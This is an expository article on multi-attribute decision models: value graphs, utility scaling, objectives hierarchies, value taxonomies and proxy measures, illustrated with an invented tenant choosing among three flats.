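# How decision models connect abstract values to measurable features and options

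## Options, features and values: the parts of the model

A decision model describes a choice by connecting what an agent cares about with facts about the courses of action open to it. The agent is usually a person, but it may be a company, a public body or a piece of software. Decision theorists and decision analysts use such models when the agent wants several things and can't get them all from any one course of action. Someone choosing a flat, for example, may find that the cheap one is far from the centre and the large one is expensive.

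One common kind of model has three layers. An *option* is a choice open to the agent. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of an option's outcome, such as rent or floor area. A *value* is something abstract that the agent cares about but has no instrument to measure, such as comfort or fairness. Arrows lead from features to the values they bear on, and from values to the agent's overall judgement. Decision analysts tend to write "attribute" for a feature and "objective" for a value, and some computer scientists call a feature a "property".

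### Why an agent needs features

Someone who wants a comfortable flat has to choose among flats that each have a rent, a floor area and a street outside the bedroom window. She can check or at least estimate these features before she signs, and she infers from them whether the flat will be comfortable. *CAVA*, a framework by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues for software that reasons about values, defines a value as a factor in the decision that one cannot model as an observable thing, so features have to stand in for it.

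Putting a price on everything does not solve this problem for many public decisions. *Multiple Objective Decision Making* (2015) gives the example of national defence, where planners want deterrence but no market sells it by the unit. A tenant faces a milder version of the same difficulty. Rent is already in euros, but a quieter night has no market price that would suit everyone.

Naming the features also reveals disagreements about what a value means. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) describes uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday jobs. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean a balance between requests and offers, so that nobody kept asking for help without ever offering it. A community that supports older people rejected this definition because its older members mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. For them, fairness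 meant that the volunteers shared the work evenly. Both groups value fairness, but the first needs to count requests against offers, while the second needs to count tasks per volunteer. A rule that does well on one measure can do badly on the other.

The same thing happens with more ordinary values. In *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues imagine two house buyers who both want fun. One takes fun to mean living near the centre and the other takes it to mean living close to nature, so they will look up different facts about the same house.

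### Arrows without loops

A directed acyclic graph links these parts. A graph is a set of points, or nodes, with lines between some of them. It is directed if every line is an arrow, and acyclic if following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. In a *value graph*, the nodes are features and values, and an arrow, or *influence*, means that one node affects another. Every path of influences ends at a single node, the *root*, which stands for the agent's overall judgement.

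The graph must not contain loops because, if comfort depended on fun and fun on comfort, nobody could work out either without already having the other. Without loops, one can start from the features and work out the values above them one step at a time. Every path reaches the root because the graph is finite and the root is the only node with no outgoing arrow. *Conflict Transformation and Management. From Cognitive Maps to Value Trees* (2023), which turns maps of influence into trees of values, has a similar end point, a fundamental value that all the others influence, directly or indirectly, and that influences none of them.

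A tree would be simpler, but in a tree each item hangs from one parent only, and real cases break that rule quickly. For the first of the two house buyers, the neighbourhood bears on fun, because some neighbourhoods are more central, and also on comfort, because some are quieter. By centrality he ranks downtown first, a village second and a suburb last. By quietness the village comes first, the suburb second and downtown last. So a downtown address counts both for a house and against it. Osman and d'Inverno choose a graph over a tree for a similar reason: equal treatment is a more specific form of both social justice and equality. (Their arrows run from the general to the specific, so a reader who moves between the two literatures has to turn the drawing upside down.)

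An arrow between floor area and comfort means only that floor area matters to comfort, not how much. The model needs a separate rule that more space makes for more comfort. Van der Weide and colleagues allow exceptions to this rule, so a house that is better for size *tends* to be better for comfort.

### Three flats

A small invented example, adapted from the house-buying case, illustrates the parts of the model. In the original, a buyer who wants low costs, fun and comfort can stay in a 60 m² house in a suburb, buy 50 m² downtown for $220,000, or buy 100 m² in a village for $190,000. In the invented version, a tenant chooses among three flats, and two separate numbers, travel time and noise, replace the neighbourhood, which affected two values at once.

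| Flat | Monthly cost | Travel time to the centre | Floor area | Night noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €900 | 40 min | 70 m² | 40 dB |
| B | €1,200 | 10 min | 50 m² | 60 dB |
| C | €1,500 | 25 min | 90 m² | 50 dB |

The graph has four features at the bottom. Arrows go from monthly cost to thrift, from travel time to fun, and from both floor area and night noise to comfort. Thrift, fun and comfort each have an arrow to the root, which is the tenant's overall judgement of a flat. The flats are below the graph. The *outcome function* connects them to it, and is the rule that gives the state of each feature under each option. Here the rule is the table, which gives the night noise for flat B as 60 dB.

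### Complete and partial orderings

The tenant can rank the flats by any one feature. The order is A, B, C by cost (cheapest first); B, C, A by travel time; C, A, B by floor area; and A, C, B by noise.

All four are weak orders, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions. *Completeness* means that for any two options, the agent judges one to be at least as good as the other. *Transitivity* means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is that breaking it costs money. A tenant living in A who preferred B to A, C to B and A to C would pay a little for each move and end up back in A with less money.

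Completeness is harder to defend. Many philosophers think a rational agent need not be able to compare, for example, a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. An ordering that is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked is a *partial* ordering.

Ranking the flats by comfort leaves a gap. Flat B is the smallest and the loudest, so on any ordinary reading it comes last. But C has 20 m² more than A, and A is 10 dB quieter than C, and the graph doesn't determine which of the two is more comfortable. This gap differs from a tie because the tenant hasn't judged the two flats equally comfortable.

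The arrows and the four rankings alone do not let the tenant put any pair of flats in order at the root, because each flat in a pair is better than the other on at least one feature. A is cheaper, larger and quieter than B, but has a longer travel time. A is cheaper and quieter than C, but C is larger and nearer the centre. B is cheaper and nearer the centre than C, but smaller and louder.

### Utility functions and scores

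A utility function gives each option a number, such that one option gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. The ordering of the flats by comfort has no utility function because it is incomplete. Assigning numbers to A and C would either rank one above the other or make them equal, and the tenant has done neither.

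The meaning of the numbers depends on the type of utility function. In an *ordinal* utility only the order counts, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. An *interval* utility also shows how far apart the options lie. The classic way to find those distances is to offer lotteries, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose she would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery that gives her Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam otherwise. Then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 if they are 1 and 5. Bangkok's relative position stays the same whatever starting point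 and unit one chooses.

A model with several features needs numbers on a common scale before it can combine them. Two car routes in Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency, measured by time, and −2.0 for sustainability, measured by fuel. The highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2, which gives it the higher total, −3.3 against −3.8. Measuring time in a unit sixty times smaller, such as minutes instead of hours, gives the city route the higher total, −110 against −127.2, even though the trips and the driver are the same. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result of any such combination depends on the units.

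A standard remedy is to scale every feature from 0 to 1, as Keeney (1975) does for utilities in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*. For the flats, the simplest version divides a flat's distance from the worst state on offer by the distance between the worst state and the best. Flat B costs €300 less than the most expensive flat, and the cheapest flat costs €600 less, so Flat B's score for cost is 300/600 = 0.5.

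| Flat | Cost | Travel time | Floor area | Night noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A score of 0 means only that a flat comes last among these three, so a 40-minute journey may still be bearable. The scores also change with the range. If a fourth flat came on the market at €2,100, B's score for cost would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 even though its rent stayed the same.

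The straight line between worst and best rests on a stronger assumption, that the step from €1,500 to €1,200 is worth exactly as much as the step from €1,200 to €900. A tenant whose budget stops at €1,250 would disagree. If the 0.5 for €1,200 is read as an interval utility, she should be indifferent between paying €1,200 for certain and tossing a coin between €900 and €1,500, which can be checked by asking her. If she prefers the certain €1,200, her utility for that rent is above 0.5. The example uses the straight line to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, not as a finding about tenants.

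### Where the model comes from

Decision analysts developed much of this framework in the 1970s. In Keeney's survey, the decision maker begins by stating her objectives and, for each one, an attribute, which is a scale that measures how far an option achieves it. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with multiple objectives* (1976) became the standard textbook for this approach. The objectives hierarchy comes from the same school and splits a broad aim into narrower ones until each has a scale. Keeney later argued in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that people should state their values before they list their options. His example was air pollution, where the people setting standards had focused on parts per million and neglected health, visibility and jobs.

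Ronald Howard and James Matheson contributed the influence diagram, a directed acyclic graph of decisions, uncertain quantities and a payoff. Sources differ on when it originated. *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006) dates its first use to 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf that helped to value information from the US Defense Intelligence Agency. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* puts the invention in the mid-1970s, and Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, puts it in the late 1970s. The founding paper, *Influence Diagrams*, was a 1981 technical report that was hard to find until a journal printed it in 2005. In it, Howard and Matheson recommend the diagram as a description that a computer can process and a lay person can read.

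Computer scientists began using value graphs because they wanted software that could act for people and explain its choices. Van der Weide and colleagues presented their version at a workshop in 2010, and McKinlay and colleagues build on it directly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want to learn the parts of the model from examples and observed choices. They treat a value as a label that gets its meaning from a function measuring how well each option satisfies that value. An agent's *value system* is a weak order over the options, built on those functions. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses much the same definition and assumes that a weighted sum can express the order.

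*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects to this kind of compression, arguing that a single utility number flattens the hierarchy of a person's values and loses much of the information in it. That objection concerns the step from the graph to the number, but one can also ask how much the graph shows about an agent's priorities in the first place. Suppose three tenants have the same value graph, agreeing on every arrow and score above. One ranks thrift highest and rents A, another ranks fun highest and rents B, and the third ranks comfort highest, with space before quiet, and rents C. What would each tenant have to add to the graph before someone else could work out which flat she should take?

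## Building the graph of values

The three tenants cannot usefully rank comfort, fun and thrift until they agree on what each word covers. If one counts good sleep as part of comfort and another counts it as part of health, "comfort first" may lead them to different flats. Someone therefore has to build the graph before the tenants set priorities. She takes a word such as comfort and breaks it down until she reaches something she can check, such as the noise at night.

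### Parts and means

An arrow from quiet to comfort can mean that quiet is part of what the tenant understands by comfort, or that quiet helps bring comfort about, for example by letting her sleep. Keeney distinguishes these relations in *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for engineers in the oil and gas industry. A *fundamental objective* matters in itself, as life and health do, while a *means objective* matters only because it helps to achieve a fundamental one.

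His example is an oil pipeline. Environmental effects divide into effects on water quality and effects on plants, animals and their habitats. Health and safety effects divide by who is at risk (workers or the public), when (construction or operation) and the type of harm (injury, illness or death). Using all three divisions gives twelve combinations. Each item is part of the one above it. An injury to a worker during construction is by definition a harm to health and safety, so the connection needs no evidence. Decision analysts call such a tree a *fundamental objectives hierarchy*.

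The means form a *means-ends network*. Following authorised safety procedures helps ensure good construction, which helps prevent accidents once the pipeline is running. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths and less environmental damage. They also mean less downtime, and so lower repair costs and higher revenue. Each link is a claim about cause and effect that could be false. For example, a crew could follow every procedure and still build a bad pipeline.

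The tenant can tell the two relations apart by imagining that quiet no longer affects her sleep, perhaps because she has found earplugs that let her sleep through anything. She would then have no reason to pay for quiet if she wanted it only for sleep, but she would still have one if quiet is part of what she means by comfort.

### Counting one concern twice

Keeney compares options on the fundamental objectives alone. Including the means as well would count the same thing twice. For example, flat B is cheaper and nearer the centre, while flat C is larger and quieter, so each has two points in its favour. Suppose the tenant wants quiet only so that she can sleep, but lists "good sleep" as a further value next to "quiet". C does better on sleep only because it is quieter, yet it now leads by three points to two, even though neither the flats nor her wishes have changed.

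Counting the same concern more than once distorts a crude points tally for choosing a flat, and it distorts better methods too. In a weighted sum, it inflates the total of whichever option benefits from the repeated concern.

The tenant can still use the 50 dB noise reading as evidence of how well she would sleep, but she has to stop giving separate credit for quiet. If she also enjoys a quiet evening for its own sake, she can keep both values, provided that she judges quiet only for evenings and sleep only for nights.

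An item can correctly have two arrows leading from it. The house buyer's neighbourhood, for example, affects both fun and comfort, which are separate concerns. The graph can also include a means to a value. In the graph of the three flats, the arrow from travel time to fun is causal, since a ten-minute journey isn't part of having fun. It does no harm there because travel time stands in for fun, which the tenant can't measure before she moves, and nothing else in the graph counts the same evenings out.

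Data on the options can help identify objectives that repeat the same concern. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, suggest checking whether the options that do well on one objective also do well on another. If they do, the two objectives may overlap, like a lake's ecological quality and its water quality. One may be a means to the other, as when a low phosphorus load helps avoid eutrophication, the overgrowth of algae caused by excess nutrients. Or both may have a common cause. For example, poor repair of sewer pipes can pollute groundwater and also lead to broken pipes, and someone may well care about each of those separately.

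So a correlation alone doesn't justify deleting anything, but it is a reason to look more closely. The three flats' scores for floor area and quiet have a correlation of 0.5, but C's larger size isn't what makes it quieter than B. Three flats are also far too few to support any general claim. The scores for travel time and quiet have a correlation of −1, because flats nearer the centre are louder. Marttunen and colleagues treat a strong negative correlation as a sign of a trade-off that could decide the outcome. Here, a tenant who wants both short journeys and quiet nights will have to give up some of one.

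### Questions that bring out the arrows

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people listing their objectives for a decision without help often miss up to half of those they later acknowledge to be important, even when the decision has serious consequences for them. According to Keeney's column, the objectives they miss matter to them about as much as the ones they list. He advises writing a wish list, trying to double its length, and then asking of each item why one cares about it, what one means by it and whether it belongs to some more general value.

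*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) gives a similar set of four questions from a decision analysis textbook by Clemen and Reilly. Two of the questions follow part-whole relations, and the other two follow means-end relations.

| Question | Direction | A tenant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do you mean by that? | From a whole to its parts | "By comfort I mean space and quiet." |
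| Of what more general objective is this an aspect? | From a part to the whole | "Quiet is an aspect of comfort." |
| Why is that important? | From a means to its end | "With a short journey I'd go out more." |
| How can this objective be achieved? | From an end to its means | "I'd go out more if I lived near the centre." |

"Why is that important?" is the most useful question for identifying a means that looks like an end. Suppose the tenant has written "near a tram stop" on her list. She wants a tram stop nearby because it shortens the journey to the centre, and she wants a shorter journey so that she can see her friends more often. When asked why seeing them more often matters, she says it's just what she wants. The tram stop and the short journey are means, and seeing her friends is an end.

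For this decision, she can stop at the evenings with friends. She could go further and answer that friends are part of a happy life, but a happy life also depends on her work, her health and much else that a choice of flat hardly affects, so it would do little to help her compare these three flats. In the other direction, she stops asking what she means once she reaches something she can measure or at least estimate.

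The hierarchy of ends is useful for judging options, but the network of means is still worth writing down because it helps people think of new ones. Keeney takes each objective, whether a means or an end, and asks what would improve that one alone. A tenant who does this with travel time may notice that an electric bicycle would bring flat A within reach of the centre.

Market researchers use the upward question in *laddering*, an interview method that Jonathan Gutman and Thomas Reynolds developed in the 1980s. The interviewer starts from a difference between products that the consumer herself has noticed and keeps asking why it matters to her. Her answers tend to move from an attribute of the product to a consequence of using it, and then to a personal value, a sequence Gutman called a means-end chain. After many interviews, the researchers count how often each link came up and map the frequent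 ones, with attributes at the bottom and values at the top.

Such a map looks much like a value graph, but it describes a group of people. A path from bottom to top may combine links that different consumers mentioned, so no one may hold the whole chain. The interviewer's "why" also does not separate parts from means. "Because it's comfortable" and "because it helps me sleep" are both good answers, and both appear on the map as the same kind of line. Someone who wanted to use a ladder to compare options would have to go back and ask which links were parts and which were means.

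### When to stop adding

One can build the graph from the top, by listing general values and dividing them, or from the bottom, by collecting specific concerns and grouping them. Many projects do both. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) describe their work with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The hospital had already fixed four values from medical ethics: autonomy, justice, beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (doing no harm). In discussion, the doctors also came up with cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life.

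Bond and colleagues studied people who list too few objectives. Marttunen and colleagues see the opposite problem in public decisions about water, energy or transport, where the lists grow too long. They attribute the difference to the setting. An individual thinking alone forgets objectives, whereas a public project involves many parties who each know their own field in detail, scientists who want all their indicators included, and sometimes people who add an objective because it is likely to favour the option they already prefer.

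To decide whether to keep an objective, Keeney and Raiffa's textbook suggests asking whether the best course of action could change if the objective were left out. Marttunen and colleagues believe that few analysts use this test, presumably because the question is so hard to answer in one's head. They propose instead that experts rate how important each objective is and how much the options differ on it. An objective rated low on both is a candidate for removal.

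Marttunen and colleagues tried their methods on two finished projects. One was a plan for wastewater in a Swiss catchment near Zürich, with thirteen options and nineteen objectives at the lowest level. One objective was to keep biocides from seeping into the groundwater through structures such as permeable paving. Every option scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so at that level of precision the objective couldn't favour any of them, however much people cared about clean groundwater. Marttunen and colleagues note that it can still make sense to keep such an objective, so that the people concerned can see that somebody considered it. The original stakeholders took no part in the reanalysis, so we don't know from it whether they would have accepted a shorter list.

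### From values to design requirements

Engineers also work down from abstract values, because they need to end with a specification. Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology at TU Delft, proposes a hierarchy with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of one of his lectures, describes his example of housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare. Two norms that serve it are that hens should have enough living space and nests to lay in. The norm about space becomes a requirement of at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, with a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

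An engineer can check those figures with a tape measure, but she can't derive them from the idea of animal welfare. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, describes each layer of the hierarchy as a translation of the one above rather than a deduction from it. In its example, autonomy might become a norm against steering users' decisions, and then a requirement that the system always show users their options for action.

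A cage can meet every requirement at the bottom of the hierarchy and still serve animal welfare badly, because the requirements may be a poor translation of that value. The 450 cm² requirement, for example, is about three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. When someone at the lecture asked whether people who care about animal welfare should design battery cages at all, Van de Poel agreed that the question of what to design matters morally, but said that his approach does not cover it.

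Part of the trouble may lie in the first step. In slides on the website of KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel separates *conceptualisation*, which clarifies what a value means in general, from *specification*, which makes it definite enough to guide action in a particular context. The Delft Design for Values Institute criticises his diagram of the hierarchy for having no level for conceptualisation, and gives an example where that level changes the design. A hospital designing a private system for patient records may take privacy to mean that only authorised staff can open each part of a record, or that patients control information about themselves. Under the second meaning, the default would be to give access to the patient alone.

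For the hens, the missing level also determines which kind of arrow to draw. If welfare means that a hen can live as her natural needs require, room to move is part of her welfare. If welfare means how the hen feels, which one might judge from signs of stress, room to move is a means to welfare, and how much each extra square centimetre helps is an open question. Under this second definition, scoring a cage on both floor area and stress would count one concern twice, but under the first, floor area deserves its own credit.

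Van de Poel also suggests drawing several hierarchies for one project to find out where people disagree. Two farmers may agree on what welfare is and that it requires space, but differ on the number of square centimetres. Two others may have different ideas of welfare, in which case negotiating the number won't resolve their disagreement.

### Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy

The Delft hierarchy is a drawing for people to discuss. Osman and d'Inverno supply the exact definition a computer needs. Their *value taxonomy* is a directed acyclic graph with three components, written (N, E, I).

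N is the set of nodes, which are of two types. A *label node* names an abstract concept, such as fairness. A *property node* states a condition that a computer can check, such as a member offering help more often than she asks for it. E is the set of arrows, each running from a more general concept to a more specific one. No arrow may leave a property node, so the measurable conditions are always at the bottom. I is the importance function, which gives a node a number or leaves its importance undefined.

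The fairness taxonomy for the uHelp app has two branches. The first leads to reciprocity, then to balanced give and take, and ends in two alternative properties. The second leads to fair treatment, which divides into an even division of work and a fitting reward. The property for even division is that the distribution of tasks among volunteers differs from a perfectly even one by less than some threshold. Fitting reward has no property because nobody had yet specified how to check it.

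The two properties for give and take show how a definition can improve with use. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that first compares a member's requests with the number of times others chose her to help. Some members volunteer and never get chosen, so the app stops them from asking for help, through no fault of theirs. The community then adds a property that compares requests with offers instead. (The formula as printed requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, which is true only of members who ask more than they offer. The surrounding text calls for the opposite. A condition that a computer can check may still be the wrong condition.)

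Every arrow in the taxonomy means "is a more specific form of", so something that is only a means to a value does not belong there if the builders follow the definition strictly. Repetition can still arise in another way, because the taxonomy is a graph rather than a tree. For example, equal treatment has two parents, social justice and equality, both of which come under universalism. How much this matters depends on the rule for assigning importance to values.

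According to that rule, a parent's importance has to be an aggregate of its children's. In their examples, Osman and d'Inverno use the simple average:

importance of the parent = (sum of the children's importance) / (number of children)

Suppose fairness has two children, reciprocity and fair treatment, each with importance 0.8. The parent gets their average, (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8. The group then notices a minor third aspect of fairness, such as taking turns to choose tasks, and gives it 0.2. The parent drops to (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6, so fairness now ranks below a value at 0.7 that it previously ranked above. This happens even though nobody cares any less about reciprocity or fair treatment, and the group has found another reason to care about fairness.

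The average also gives a repeated concept extra influence. If social justice and equality each have two children, equal treatment and one other, equal treatment makes up half of the importance of universalism, and the other two children make up a quarter each.

Osman and d'Inverno present the simple average as one possible choice, but their formal rule allows any aggregation with three properties: the order of the children doesn't matter, the parent has the same importance as its children when theirs are all equal, and raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's. Together these properties keep the parent's importance between the lowest and highest among its children. Taking the highest importance satisfies all three and would have left fairness at 0.8 in the example, but it would also give 0.8 to a value with one aspect at 0.8 and nine at 0.1.

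No permitted rule can make a value more important than its most important part. Osman and d'Inverno intend this restriction, but it is open to doubt. A tenant might rate space and quiet at 0.5 each and thrift at 0.6, yet care more about comfort, which gives her both space and quiet, than about thrift. If the parts of a value are separate reasons to care about it, one would expect their importance to add up, which an average doesn't allow.

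The rule can also conflict with people's direct ratings of a parent. If a group rates fairness at 0.9 and one of its two children at 0.5, the other child would have to be 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is above the scale's maximum of 1.

Zeros cause another difficulty. For the community that supports older people, Osman and d'Inverno set both give-and-take properties to 0 and the even division of work to 0.9, and they let the nodes above inherit the 0.9. But averaging over the whole taxonomy would give reciprocity 0 and fair treatment 0.9, so fairness would get only 0.45. Getting 0.9 requires removing the zero branches before averaging. That is reasonable if 0 means "has nothing to do with fairness here", but less so if it means "is a part of fairness that we don't care about".

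### CAVA's components and constraints

CAVA, the framework of McKinlay and colleagues, has no importance numbers. The arrows in its graph point the other way, from the specific to the general, and the graph includes the options from the start. A CAVA model consists of five sets and two functions. The three flats fit it without change.

| Component | In the example of the flats |
|---|---|
| Values | Thrift, fun, comfort and the root |
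| Features | Monthly cost, travel time, floor area, night noise |
| Options | Flats A, B and C |
| Influences | Four arrows from features to values, three from values to the root |
| Perspectives | For comfort, less noise is better than more |
| Feature evaluation function | The states a feature can have, such as the possible noise levels in decibels |
| Outcome function | The night noise under option B is 60 dB |

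A *perspective* ranks the states of a feature from the standpoint of a value, or ranks the features or values that influence the same value. CAVA builds its arguments for and against options from these rankings. The model can also change with the circumstances, such as the weather in the garden sprinkler example.

An influence is a pair (x, y), where x is a feature or a value and y is always a value, so no arrow ever points at a feature. McKinlay and colleagues set six conditions on influences:

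1. Every feature influences at least one value.
2. Every value has at least one feature or value that influences it.
3. No value influences itself, directly or through other values.
4. The root influences nothing.
5. The items that influence a value are either all features or all values, never a mixture.
6. A value that influences no other value except the root must influence the root, and a value that does influence some other value may not influence the root as well.

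The first condition keeps out unused features. If the colour of the front door doesn't affect anything the tenant cares about, it doesn't belong in the model.

The next two conditions guarantee that every value rests on something measurable. Every value has an incoming arrow, so a walk backwards along the arrows can continue whenever it reaches a value. The graph is finite and has no loops, so the walk must end, and it can only end at a feature, because only features have no incoming arrows. The "fitting reward" value in the uHelp taxonomy would fail this test. McKinlay and colleagues would leave it out until someone could say how to recognise a fitting reward, whereas Osman and d'Inverno keep it as a reminder of unfinished work. Keeping it suits a discussion among stakeholders, but an ungrounded value doesn't help to compute a choice.

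The graph of the flats has a node for thrift because of the ban on mixtures. Fun and comfort are values that influence the root, so no feature may influence it directly. Monthly cost must therefore influence the root through thrift, even if the tenant simply dislikes paying rent and a direct arrow would express that. Similarly, if she decided that privacy was also part of comfort, she would have to put new values, such as spaciousness and quiet, between comfort and its two features. McKinlay and colleagues want a clear separation between values that rest on features and values that rest on other values, even though this adds a few nodes that provide no information.

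The last condition blocks one form of double counting. If quiet influences health, and health influences the root, the tenant may not draw a second arrow from quiet directly to the root. But she may draw arrows from quiet to both health and comfort, so that quiet influences the root by two paths. This is a mistake if both paths represent the same concern, but CAVA's arrows don't show whether one value is part of another or a means to it. The conditions ensure that one can work through the graph from bottom to top, but they can't ensure that it describes what she wants.

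### What the root assumes

The ban on loops may look like a philosophical commitment. At the Delft lecture, someone asked how to argue that a value such as privacy is important. Van de Poel answered that one has to appeal to other values, for instance by arguing that privacy is a precondition for moral autonomy. Such reasoning may end in a most fundamental value for which there is no further argument or, on a coherence view of justification, in a network of values that justify one another. CAVA can't represent such a network, because the arrows between the values would form a loop.

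A tenant who holds the coherence view can still use the graph to trace how a flat's rent and noise bear on her values. She can leave out the arrows that show comfort and fun supporting each other, because she isn't using the graph to justify those values.

A graph can have a single root even if the agent has several ultimate values. McKinlay and colleagues put the root at the point where further abstraction is impossible or unnecessary. It may stand for one ultimate value, such as utility, or for several values that the agent cannot compare, gathered into one node so that the arrows have an endpoint. A tenant who thinks thrift, fun and comfort are all just sources of happiness can therefore draw the same graph as one who thinks they have no common measure. The second tenant can leave the three values unranked at the root, in which case the graph shows what each flat has in its favour but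 does not determine which one to choose.

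## Choosing features that stand for a value

CAVA's conditions require every value to depend on at least one feature, but whoever builds the graph chooses which feature to use. To judge how well she would sleep in flat B, the tenant could measure the noise at night, ask the previous occupant, or move in and count her good nights. Each method gives her a different model and might lead her to choose a different flat.

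### Natural, constructed and proxy measures

Decision analysts distinguish three kinds of measure. A *natural* measure is a commonly used scale that measures the concern itself, such as euros per month for the tenant's rent. A *constructed* measure is a scale created for the decision at hand, with a description of each level. A *proxy* measures something else that is associated with the concern, such as night noise for bad sleep.

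The tenant has no natural measure of fun, so she might construct one. At level 2 she could join her friends after work on the spur of the moment, at level 1 she would have to plan it that morning, and at level 0 she would see them only at weekends. Flats B, C and A, with journeys of 10, 25 and 40 minutes, might score 2, 1 and 0. This scale is closer to what she wants than journey time is, but she has to use her judgement to place each flat on it.

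The wording of a constructed scale can also unintentionally settle a comparison that the value graph left open. For example, a comfort scale might have the levels "roomy and quiet", "roomy or quiet" and "neither". Flat A is quiet and flat C is roomy, so both fall on the middle level and count as equally comfortable.

In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) name five properties that a good measure should have. For each property, the table gives an invented measure for the flats that lacks it.

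| Property | What it asks for | A measure that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | A level means the same to everyone | "Moderate" street noise, which could be 45 dB to one landlord and 60 dB to another |
| Comprehensive | The measure covers all that matters about the concern | Daytime travel time, if the trams stop at midnight and she likes to stay out later |
| Direct | It describes the consequence she cares about | Decibels in the bedroom, if she cares about sleep |
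| Operational | She can get the information in time to use it | The number of good nights in her first year in the flat |
| Understandable | She can grasp what a difference on the scale amounts to | Decibels again: sound at 60 dB carries a hundred times the power of sound at 40 dB, but the figure is only half as large again |

Direct measures are often impractical, so people use proxies. A count of good nights is the most direct measure, but the tenant can't get it before she signs the lease. She can get a rough noise reading in one evening with a phone.

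### The belief inside a proxy's weight

Suppose the tenant says that each decibel less is worth €5 a month to her. This sounds like a statement about her tastes. But if she minds noise only because it keeps her awake, the figure is the product of two others:

worth of one decibel less = (worth of one more good night) × (good nights gained per decibel less)

She might value a good night's sleep at €10 and believe that each extra decibel of noise takes away half a good night a month. The €10 is a preference, but her estimate of how noise affects her sleep is a belief that may be wrong.

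A second tenant also offers €5 per decibel, but she values a good night at €25 and thinks each decibel takes away only 0.2 good nights. Someone who knew only the €5 figure would assume the two tenants have the same preferences. Suppose both read a sleep study they trust, which puts the loss at 0.2 nights per decibel. The first tenant should lower her offer to €2 per decibel, which makes the 20 dB difference between flats A and B worth €40 a month to her instead of €100. The second tenant has no reason to change her offer, because the study matches what she already believed.

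The relation between noise and sleep may not be linear either. Suppose she expects 27 good nights a month at 40 dB, 25 at 50 dB and 16 at 60 dB. At €10 a night, going from 60 dB to 50 dB is worth €90, but going from 50 dB to 40 dB is worth only €20, so no single price per decibel fits both steps. Flat C, at 50 dB, scored 0.5 for noise on the scale from 0 to 1, but its score for sleep is (25 − 16)/(27 − 16), or about 0.82. Scoring decibels linearly therefore makes flat C look worse for sleep than she believes it is.

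Keeney and Raiffa suspected that people can't reliably make such inferences in their heads. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, tested this with decisions about pollution control. Each participant weighed the cost of control against pollution-related illness in one set of judgements, and against the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness, in another. Her answers about illness, combined with the link between emissions and illness, imply a weight for emissions, which one can compare with the weight she actually gave them.

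Nearly all the participants gave emissions too much weight. The bias was large, and it substantially reduced expected utility in the study's simulated policy decisions. Fischer and colleagues compared three explanations. People might replace each level of emissions with their best guess at the illness it would cause, or with the worst case. Or they might weight emissions by how important they think health is in general, without working out how much illness a given cut in emissions would prevent. The results strongly favoured the last explanation.

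The tenant would make the same mistake if she counted the full range of noise as equal to the full range of rent because sleep and money matter about equally to her. Rents run from €900 to €1,500, so the 20 dB between the quietest and loudest flats would be worth €600 a month. By her original figures, that difference is worth €100, for ten good nights at €10 each.

A high weight on a proxy can be reasonable, however. Someone who also dislikes smog itself has a reason to give emissions more weight than their effect on illness alone would justify.

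### Predicting first, valuing second

Butler, Dyer and Jia proposed a remedy in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* (2006). It is meant for someone who receives a list of attributes, as a tenant does from a letting agent, before she has thought about her objectives. She first names her objectives, then builds a model that predicts from the attributes how well each option would do on each objective. Finally, she states her preferences over the objectives alone.

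For the tenant, the prediction is the number of good nights (27, 25 and 16), and the preference is the €10 she places on each one. When a new sleep study appears, she revises the prediction but not the preference. She can ask a sleep researcher for help with the prediction, but only she can say what a good night is worth to her.

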